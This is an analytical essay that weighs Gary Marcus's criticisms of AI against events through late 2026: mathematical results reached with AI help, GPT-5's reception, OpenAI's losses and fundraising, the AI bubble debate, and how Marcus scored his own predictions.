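In December 2024, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, divided AI's critics into those who think it is fake and bad and those who think it is real and dangerous, and he put Marcus in the first group. Marcus and many others objected, and Newton returned to the dispute in *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. The label was unfair to Marcus, who had told the Senate that AI was dangerous and who expects AGI to come. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus agrees with Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, that AGI will matter a great deal, and disputes only that it is imminent.

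Newton's broader complaint, that sceptics are too slow to notice what AI can do, has more merit. Marcus admitted to Greene that he had expected IBM's Watson to lose on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and that he hadn't foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be. He later learned that nearly all *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, which made the contest easier for a machine than it looked. He has looked for similar explanations for the mathematical results of 2026.

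In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

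In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The proof runs to 250,000 pages and, as far as he knew, introduced no new concepts. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that would be of little use in biology or business. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalise.

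His point about verification is the most important of these. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can make many attempts and keep what works. No program can check a diagnosis or a business plan that way. Marcus (2026) had already written, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, that an earlier set of OpenAI results might be a real step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean. OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate, so outsiders couldn't tell which it was.

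The point about human guidance is weaker, because it doesn't apply to every result. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core of its refutation with no human input. Marcus also gives Lean too much credit if he means it did the reasoning. Lean checks steps and can fill in routine ones, but something else has to find the strategy. In 2012 Marcus warned that deep learning would not be good at abstraction and formal reasoning. Systems with a neural network at their centre now do formal reasoning that mathematicians had failed to do for generations. He can still say that a network without tools would have failed, but that claim is much smaller than it seemed in 2012.

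Paid work is a better test of whether the progress extends beyond mathematics. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Lean can't check a freelance project, so the Deep Blue comparison doesn't explain this rise.

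The same figure supports what Marcus says about reliability. An agent that falls short on nearly three projects in five needs someone to check all its work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave other evidence of weakness in unfamiliar situations, reporting in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, though that was before Astra's release. In the same month Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), named the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Marcus's long timeline depends on that gap closing slowly, but it has been closing fast on the Remote Labor Index.

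## What did Marcus say about GPT-5, OpenAI's finances and the AI bubble?

Marcus thought OpenAI had presented GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a revolution when it was only a modest improvement. He also thought investors had valued AI companies as though the revolution were certain. He and Keen discussed this in the episode *Why Even Sam Altman Wants to be Gary Marcus*. In the notes on Keen On America, Keen dates OpenAI's record revenue to "last month", meaning July, so the two probably spoke in August.

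Marcus argued firmly that GPT-5 had disappointed people and that AI companies' valuations made no sense, but he was more careful about whether the technology had stalled. In *GPT-5*, an article from the days after the launch, he saw "real progress on some dimensions" and none on others. Arguments about an AI bubble tend to treat these three claims as one, though none of them implies the others. A model can disappoint simply because its maker promised too much, and railways kept improving while many of their shareholders lost money.

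### A small advance

In that article Marcus called GPT-5 "the latest incremental advance" but "not a terrible model". He tried it for about an hour. It got several of his first questions right but did badly when he experimented with images. He thought it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released a month earlier. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect OpenAI to save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

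Keen's notes are harsher, describing GPT-5 as barely different from the older GPT-4.1. How different it seemed depended on the version a person got, because ChatGPT now sent some questions to a strong version of GPT-5 and others to a weak one. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, on the effect of this. GPT-5 ranked first with the testing company Artificial Analysis at its highest setting, but below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Someone who used only the weak version could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had made no progress.

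Much of the public anger had little to do with Marcus's argument. Platformer found GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at coding and creative writing, but reported a large backlash because OpenAI cut off access to older models when it released GPT-5. People missed the warmth of GPT-4o, one of those models. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who wrote of losing an "only friend overnight". Such complaints are evidence of how attached people get to chatbots, but not of whether bigger models have stopped improving.

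### What Altman conceded

The episode's title refers to a dinner in San Francisco at which Altman told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." He was talking about the launch, not the model. According to OODA Loop, he added that developers' traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that ChatGPT was setting a new record for users every day.

Altman also agreed that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI". He immediately added that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time.

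In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, Marcus said that Altman, who had once called him a "troll", was now playing down AGI and talking about a bubble. "It's not that I'm becoming like him," Marcus told Keen, "but that he's becoming like me."

Marcus has a fair case on AGI. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build it, but by August he was saying that nobody really knew what the term meant. The two men broadly agreed on prices but still disagreed about scaling. Altman said at the same dinner that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked computing power, and that it would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Nobody who accepted Marcus's view of scaling would plan to do that. Altman later defended GPT-5 in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Sam Altman Says the GPT-5 Haters Got It All Wrong*, where Marcus called it "the most hyped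 AI system of all time".

### OpenAI's losses and its cash

According to Keen's notes, OpenAI had $1 billion in revenue in a record month, was valued at $300 billion, was losing about $1 billion a month, and had enough cash for 6 to 18 months.

The revenue and valuation figures are both right. *OpenAI Can't Get Enough Compute* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the revenue figure for July. The valuation comes from a funding round in March 2025.

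The loss figure is too low. The journalist Ed Zitron, who obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, reports an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025, or about $1.7 billion a month, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). His larger figure of $38.5 billion includes changes in the accounting value of investors' claims when OpenAI became a for-profit company. Those changes were not spending, so the operating loss is the fairer comparison.

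The estimate of 6 to 18 months holds up better if it means how long OpenAI could last without raising more money. OpenAI had nearly $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025. That would have covered about 14 months at its 2025 rate of loss, or less than seven months at its 2026 rate of spending.

OpenAI did raise more money in March 2026, when investors agreed to put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports, however, that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Marcus had misjudged investors before. Reviewing his record at the end of 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about them, having doubted that OpenAI would get another big round.

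At the dinner, Altman responded to worries about the losses by saying, "We're profitable on inference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Inference means running a finished model for users, as opposed to training a new one. Without training costs, Altman said, OpenAI would be "a very profitable company".

The 2025 accounts don't support that for the year as a whole. OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion exceeded the $7.5 billion it cost to provide the service, but sales, marketing and administration cost another $7.3 billion. OpenAI would therefore have lost about $1.7 billion even if it had spent nothing on research and development. It also can't easily stop training new models, because its rivals would overtake it.

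OpenAI's results since then partly support both men. The 2026 figures here are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | $1.60 |
| April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $1.51 |
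| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $1.09 |

OpenAI is losing less per dollar of revenue, a good sign for a growing company, but its total losses are rising. The adjusted figures also make those losses look smaller by leaving out pay in shares. With that included, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It also expects revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion. If revenue grows much more slowly, OpenAI will need even more money from investors.

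### From OpenAI to pension funds

According to Keen's notes, trouble at one AI company could spread. OpenAI and its rivals spend much of their investors' money on computing power, and therefore on Nvidia's chips. Investors expect more of these sales, which supports Nvidia's share price. Pension funds own Nvidia shares, often through funds that track the whole market. If a big buyer fails or cuts its orders, Nvidia's shares fall and people's pensions lose value.

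The notes put Nvidia's market value at $5 trillion, which was premature. Nvidia first passed $4 trillion on 9 July 2025 (Lutz, *Nvidia makes history as first $4 trillion company*, 2025) and reached $5 trillion only on 29 October (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Becomes First $5 Trillion Firm as AI Rally Picks Up Steam*, 2025). The error doesn't affect the argument, and Nvidia and OpenAI have since become more closely connected. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's March 2026 round, so it now partly finances one of its own customers.

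OPB's *AI chipmaker Nvidia is the first $5 trillion company* (2025) notes that officials at the Bank of England and the head of the International Monetary Fund had, like Marcus, warned of a possible bubble. Most Wall Street banks disagreed. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI could save the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, $920 billion a year. Savita Subramanian of Bank of America didn't think the index was necessarily in a bubble, though she saw signs of one in smaller companies and perhaps private lending.

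In the same article Marcus argued that the prices made no sense. OpenAI took in $1 billion in July, and he guessed that it had about half the market, which implied revenue of roughly $25 billion a year for the whole industry. Nearly 500 private AI companies, each worth at least $1 billion, had a combined valuation of $2.7 trillion. Investors were therefore paying more than $100 for each dollar of yearly revenue.

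That was a reasonable description of August 2025, but it left out growth. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $27 billion in revenue, more than Marcus had estimated for the entire industry in a year. The total is slightly overstated, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its share of some. Even Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. But a valuation that looks absurd against this year's revenue may be sensible if revenue triples every year, so the argument is about how long the growth will last.

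### Paying with personal data

Marcus also predicted that OpenAI would turn to its users' data for income, as Facebook had. Some 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and they told it about their health, work and relationships. If subscriptions couldn't cover the costs and AGI didn't rescue the business, that information would be among OpenAI's most valuable assets. The notes suggest that the device OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive could increase the temptation to use that data.

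Half a year later, in February 2026, OpenAI took a step in that direction when it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort", according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

OpenAI has moved in the direction Marcus predicted, but so far he has been wrong about how important advertising would be. By the end of September, it made up about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at roughly $50 billion a year. More than half of that revenue came from business customers, who pay for the product. Advertising also doesn't necessarily involve surveillance. A company can choose an advert based on the subject of the current conversation or on a profile built from years of conversations, and Marcus's warning was about the profile.

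### An industry with one idea

The last of the five points is that the field had bet nearly everything on LLMs, with "the least intellectual diversification in AI's 80-year history", as quoted in the notes. Marcus wanted some of the money to go to neurosymbolic AI.

This scientific complaint also has business implications. If every laboratory uses the same method, none can stay ahead for long, and they have to compete on price. Marcus expected GPT-5 to lead for no more than a couple of months, and he noted that OpenAI was already cutting prices. His prediction about OpenAI's lead has held up well. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI won back some momentum partly through aggressive price cuts.

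The notes also describe the monoculture as "breaking", but it is less clear that it was. In December 2025 Marcus was encouraged that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, had voiced doubts like his. But investors went on to put far more money into companies built on LLMs than before.

### Sixteen out of seventeen

Keen had Marcus back around the new year to talk about 2026. He writes on Keen On America that 2025 "could be described as the year scripted by Gary Marcus in 2024" and asks whether Marcus is Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Marcus had already rejected the comparison in his Fortune interview, where he preferred "realist".

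The notes don't list any predictions, but Marcus published his own that December and scored his earlier ones. By his count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true.

The score is probably about right, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Nine of the seventeen predictions were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or the limited use of driverless cars. Three are nearly the same, since Marcus predicted separately that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI. He set no threshold for any of these three, so they would have come true even if models had made 90% fewer mistakes. If "high confidence" means 90% sure, he should have expected to get about 15 right.

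Some of the predictions were vague enough to suit either side. One reader rewrote the list as an optimist's, changing the prediction that AI would solve no more than four of the tasks in the Brundage bet to say that it might solve up to four. Marcus also predicted that AI agents would be unreliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases". That exception could cover the coding tools that won Anthropic much of its business.

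Some of Marcus's other predictions were risky. Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus bet flatly against that and was right.

Marcus's worst prediction was that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled in March 2025, from $157 billion to $300 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The score doesn't include this prediction because he gave it only medium confidence.

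Critics had already questioned how Marcus graded his own predictions. *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, on the forecasting site Manifold, called his verdicts on his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and relied on general consensus instead. Marcus had, for example, given himself partial credit for predicting that 2024 would be the year of disillusionment with AI. Piper's *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025) reviewed other people's forecasts for 2025 and found that disliking AI had made people bad at predicting it, because they assumed it must also be useless. This broader criticism fits Marcus only loosely, since he says he loves AI and has never called it useless.

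### The autumn of 2026

Marcus predicted that in 2026 AGI would not arrive, home robots would remain mostly demonstrations, and work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would increase. He also expected the backlash against AI to grow and AI to become an election issue for the first time, in the American midterms. AI did become an issue in the midterms, and *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on it.

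Marcus predicted that 2025 would be remembered as "the year of the peak bubble". He added that valuations might rise further before they fell, which makes the claim hard to test. If he meant that prices would peak in 2025, he was wrong, because American technology shares set a record in October 2026 and Anthropic went public that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, then fell 5.5% on 5 November, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). Chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November. For comparison, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000.

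The sell-off fits Marcus's view that AI companies were overvalued, but it isn't evidence that the technology had stalled. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction. The sell-off came in the same season as the mathematical breakthroughs.

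Falling share prices made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. This also differed from Keen's notes, in which a big AI company fails and drags down the market, because no big AI company had failed. In September OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors reduced their commitments during the sell-off, and OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

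By early December OpenAI had secured about $11 billion, enough for roughly three months at its current rate of spending. One financial adviser said no wealthy clients were interested, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, and two of its investors think it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. Half that amount would still be more than twice the $300 billion valuation that Keen's notes called inflated.
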